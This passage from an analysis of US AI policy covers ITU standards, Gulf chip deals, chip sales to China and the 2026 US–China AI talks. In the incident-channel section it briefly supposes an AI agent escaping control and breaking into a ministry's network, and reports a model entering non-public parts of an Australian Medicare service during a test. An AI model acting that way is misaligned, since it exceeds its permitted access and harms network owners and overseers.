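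CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that the conference closed on 27 November with an agreement to advance AI standards for security and interoperability. That priority would be consistent with the American amendment having been either adopted or defeated, and the ITU restricts the provisional text to authorised users.

The amendment could have worked against the plan's aim. A ban on governance and ethics work would restrain the UN, but it would not stop a Chinese company from proposing a technical standard for cameras. It might also remove a forum where other delegates could object to such a standard on ethical grounds.

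Counting delegates, proposals and committee chairs before and after July 2025 would be a good way to measure American participation, but the public evidence is much thinner. When Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in January 2026, the ITU was not on the list, and officials told the Associated Press that they wanted more American influence in standard-setting agencies where the United States competes with China. Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* reports that Bogdan-Martin, an American, won the vote in Doha with 164 of 173 votes. She first won the post in 2022, so her re-election continues an American role that predates the July 2025 plan.

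Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained at an ITU summit earlier in 2026 that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. The Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves", he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. On this evidence, the administration kept its seat at the ITU, but there is little sign that American companies or officials are doing much more of the routine committee work that produces standards.

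### Customers or partners

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in governance bodies but questioned whether the State Department had the capacity to do it. The doubt was reasonable, since the department had laid off more than 1,300 people twelve days before the plan appeared. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the reorganisation, saying it would remove duplicate offices and speed up decisions. That may be true of diplomacy in general, but standards work depends on specialists who attend the same meetings for years, and faster decisions are not much of a substitute for them.

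The think tank also objected to the plan's tone, which presents other countries mostly as potential customers or obstacles. The text supports this objection. Allies that do not follow American export controls could face secondary tariffs, and the passages on exports cover what partners will buy, with almost nothing on what they might help to design. Kratsios partly addressed this in New Delhi by announcing a programme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. The programme would give some foreign firms a share of the business, but their governments would still have no say over the rules.

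### The Gulf agreements

The largest technology partnerships of the period were with two monarchies, and Trump announced them in May 2025, two months before the plan. In Abu Dhabi, he and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined a one-gigawatt project on the site, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States that were at least as large.

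The Saudi state-owned company Humain agreed to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000, and signed a deal with AMD worth up to $10 billion.

Actual approvals came slowly and were far smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's allowance is 7% of the reported annual ceiling for the Emirates, although American companies operating there hold separate licences. In January 2026 the Emirates also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains.

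Neither country elects its national government, and Saudi courts have given people decades in prison for posts on social media. The administration can answer that Vance was warning buyers, and that in the Gulf the United States is the supplier and can attach conditions. Under Biden, G42 removed Chinese equipment to win American investment, which suggests such conditions can work. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf states would turn to Huawei.

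The threat from Huawei was weaker than this implies. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Gulf governments had no other supplier that could match the American offer, so the United States could probably have asked for more, including limits on using the chips for domestic surveillance. The Commerce Department had cited surveillance of dissidents when it restricted sales to China, and the same concern applies to a Saudi state company.

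The United States can also become dependent on its Gulf partners. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and its American data centres, and the more American companies rely on Gulf capital and electricity, the harder it becomes for Washington to enforce its conditions. Vance's argument about partners who gain leverage over time would apply here too, regardless of which country sells the chips.

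The agreements fit a policy aimed at rivals. The AI Action Plan is written in those terms, calling for the exclusion of "adversaries" and an alliance open to any willing country. In Paris, Vance warned more broadly of authoritarian regimes, a term that covers the Saudi and Emirati governments as well as the Chinese one, but the administration applied the warning only to governments it regarded as adversaries.

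## Chip sales to China and the 2026 talks with Xi Jinping

The administration worried about China more than any other adversary, yet it licensed some advanced chips for sale there. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's limits. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25% cut. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance on the measure used in the export rules.

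The following month the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. An outside laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and sales to China cannot exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the reasoning in July 2025, telling CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Vance had warned about this dependence in Paris, but here the United States is the supplier and benefits from it.

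Beijing also seems to have seen reliance on American chips as a risk. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American conditions may also have deterred buyers. Bessent thought China was probably still many years behind, so Beijing was apparently willing to accept worse chips to avoid relying on Washington.

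On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Controls on shipments alone do not stop these companies from training models on chips abroad. This access matters more as Washington approves large data centres abroad, including in the Gulf. The H200 stayed on sale under licence, and Bessent called it the most advanced chip China could buy.

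The administration therefore never refused technology partnership with China completely. It sold China its second-best chips and kept the best ones back.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May, and the US and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Bessent said during the visit that the two governments would establish a safety protocol, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Neither report describes a signed agreement.

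Bessent expected to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing, which wants the UN to lead on AI governance, was never likely to agree to that. The wording both governments published in September does not mention American values.

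In the same interview, Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities, and that he expected other companies' models to make leaps like the one made by Anthropic's Mythos. This may help explain why the Treasury secretary became the main American voice on AI risk. Bessent was talking to China about that risk, but when asked about approvals for sales of the H200 chip to China, he said they were a matter for the Commerce Department.

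### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the first US–China dialogue on AI, though Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in 2024.

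Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump was less enthusiastic. He said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

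Late on the last evening, the White House announced two developments after all. The governments had set up a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and they had agreed to open a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical but differ in two places:

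- The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

The difference in name is odd because, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's text uses "AI" throughout. The name itself matters little, but the difference is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

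### What the incident channel would need

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese ministry. Chinese officials would at first see only an intrusion from American servers. For a warning to help, several things have to happen quickly:

1. The company tells the US government, which might otherwise know no more than Beijing does.
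2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report. Without an agreed threshold, they will be tempted to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.
3. Staff on duty in both capitals pass the warning to people who understand it and can act on it.
4. China answers, and ideally checks the warning before it retaliates.

OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

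Only a rough version of the threshold is public. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of "serious incidents" involving a country's models. An official couldn't tell from either phrase whether the Australian case would count. EconoTimes found nothing public on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's also unclear what a notification would contain.

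Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline committed both governments to keep it running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to their leaders, but it set no threshold for using it. Eight years later, the two countries agreed to a reporting rule, which required them to notify each other immediately of accidents that risked a nuclear detonation. By that standard, the new channel's lack of a threshold after ten weeks isn't alarming.

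A duty to answer is probably more urgent, given China's record. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. An unanswered alert about an AI system could make matters worse, because the sender would have to guess whether the other side believed it. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, warned that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

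### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the Dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the Dialogue listed neither subject.

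Exchanging testing practices goes further than an alert line. A laboratory might, for example, explain how it checks whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, without sharing the model or the results. This is close to the limit of what counts as risk dialogue, because a detailed test for a dangerous ability can also show a rival which abilities to build. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

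Bessent said the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the leaders' approaches and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

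Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the Dialogue. Both September texts called for an exchange in November, but two days before the summit neither government had announced a date. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe a conversation between the presidents, not a session of officials. It remains unclear whether a formal round took place in November.

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen the day after, when he told CNBC that the two presidents wanted a human to "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He counted this agreement among the main achievements of the trip. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had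 explained how the agreement would work.

In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A rule covering "any" military decision would forbid a drone from picking out and attacking a single vehicle after losing contact with its operator, but a rule about major operations might not. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour is involved in each strike but has hardly judged any of them.

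The broad version would also be a big change for the United States. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike. If Trump had accepted a stricter rule, American commanders would need new orders.

Perhaps Xi repeated his usual line about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent gave the exchange a more military meaning than Beijing would. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but until Beijing confirms the new understanding, the older one is more reliable because it appeared in both governments' written accounts.

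### Trump on guardrails and regulation

Trump's own remarks changed over the autumn, though less than they seem to at first:

- **14 September:** He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- **Late September:** During Xi's visit he agreed to the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
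- **Early November:** "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
- **19 November:** He told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

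Trump moved from reluctance to conditional acceptance of guardrails but did not change his position on regulation. The two positions are compatible if guardrails are promises between governments and regulation means binding rules for companies, although he has not defined either word. The "hoax" remark does not rule out an incident channel either, because someone can dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity and still want a warning when a Chinese model breaks into an American bank's systems.

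### Why talk to a competitor

Bessent has given two main reasons for the talks. One is to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. In September he argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as countries do with other cross-border activities. The other is bargaining strength. In May he said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", and that he did not think they would happen if China were ahead.

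The second reason is weaker because the danger of an accident doesn't depend on who is ahead, though a lead may help Washington get the terms it wants. If China overtook the United States, American officials would have more reason to ask what Chinese laboratories were building and how they tested it. Former officials interviewed by Chow argued more convincingly that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That benefit would grow if China caught up, though Beijing can learn from the meetings too.

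The administration has continued to compete with China despite the talks. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

### Do the talks reward Beijing?

In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chair of the House committee on China, argued that Biden was pursuing a short-term thaw with Beijing at the expense of winning the competition. Applied to AI, their argument raises the worry that Washington will hold back on chip controls or sanctions to keep the meetings going, or teach Chinese laboratories something useful while discussing safety.

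The chip rules of 16 November are good evidence against the first part. An administration that put the talks above everything else would have waited until after Shenzhen. The H200 licences are some evidence for it, but Trump had announced those sales five months before the Beijing meeting, and the United States was taking a share of the revenue. The second part is harder to judge because the exchange of testing practices is expected but has not yet happened.

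The objection that such talks lend Beijing legitimacy has gained some support. American officials publicly complained about China's misuse of AI after the Geneva talks in 2024, but in 2026 it was Xi who proposed that the two countries work together to prevent misuse. The sentences on AI that the two governments published in September don't mention surveillance or censorship. Neither do the Newsroom America and Straits Times reports of Bessent's November speech, or his AsiaOne interview after Shenzhen.

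This silence fits the objection, but the talks may not have caused it. The Trump administration has generally shown less interest in criticising other governments over human rights, including Gulf governments with which it has no such dialogue. Bessent also criticised China over cyberattacks, but left out the abuses that mainly harm people in China.

### Are the talks too thin?

Other critics complain instead that the talks have achieved too little. New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the September summit "short on breakthroughs", and analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but also looming competition. Three presidential meetings have produced a forum, a channel whose rules are not public, and an understanding on military AI that only one side has described.

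The record supports this complaint better than it supports the fear of concessions. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build, and neither can inspect the other's laboratories. A defender of the talks could fairly reply that an alert line requires neither. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also saw significance in the two sides agreeing to continue. But both points depend on the governments filling in the details. The Geneva talks were also supposed to be a beginning, but Biden left office eight months later without a second round.

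Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their time between AI, planned tariff cuts and a trade truce, and AsiaOne expects the meeting to decide the fate of the cuts and the truce. The truce will expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
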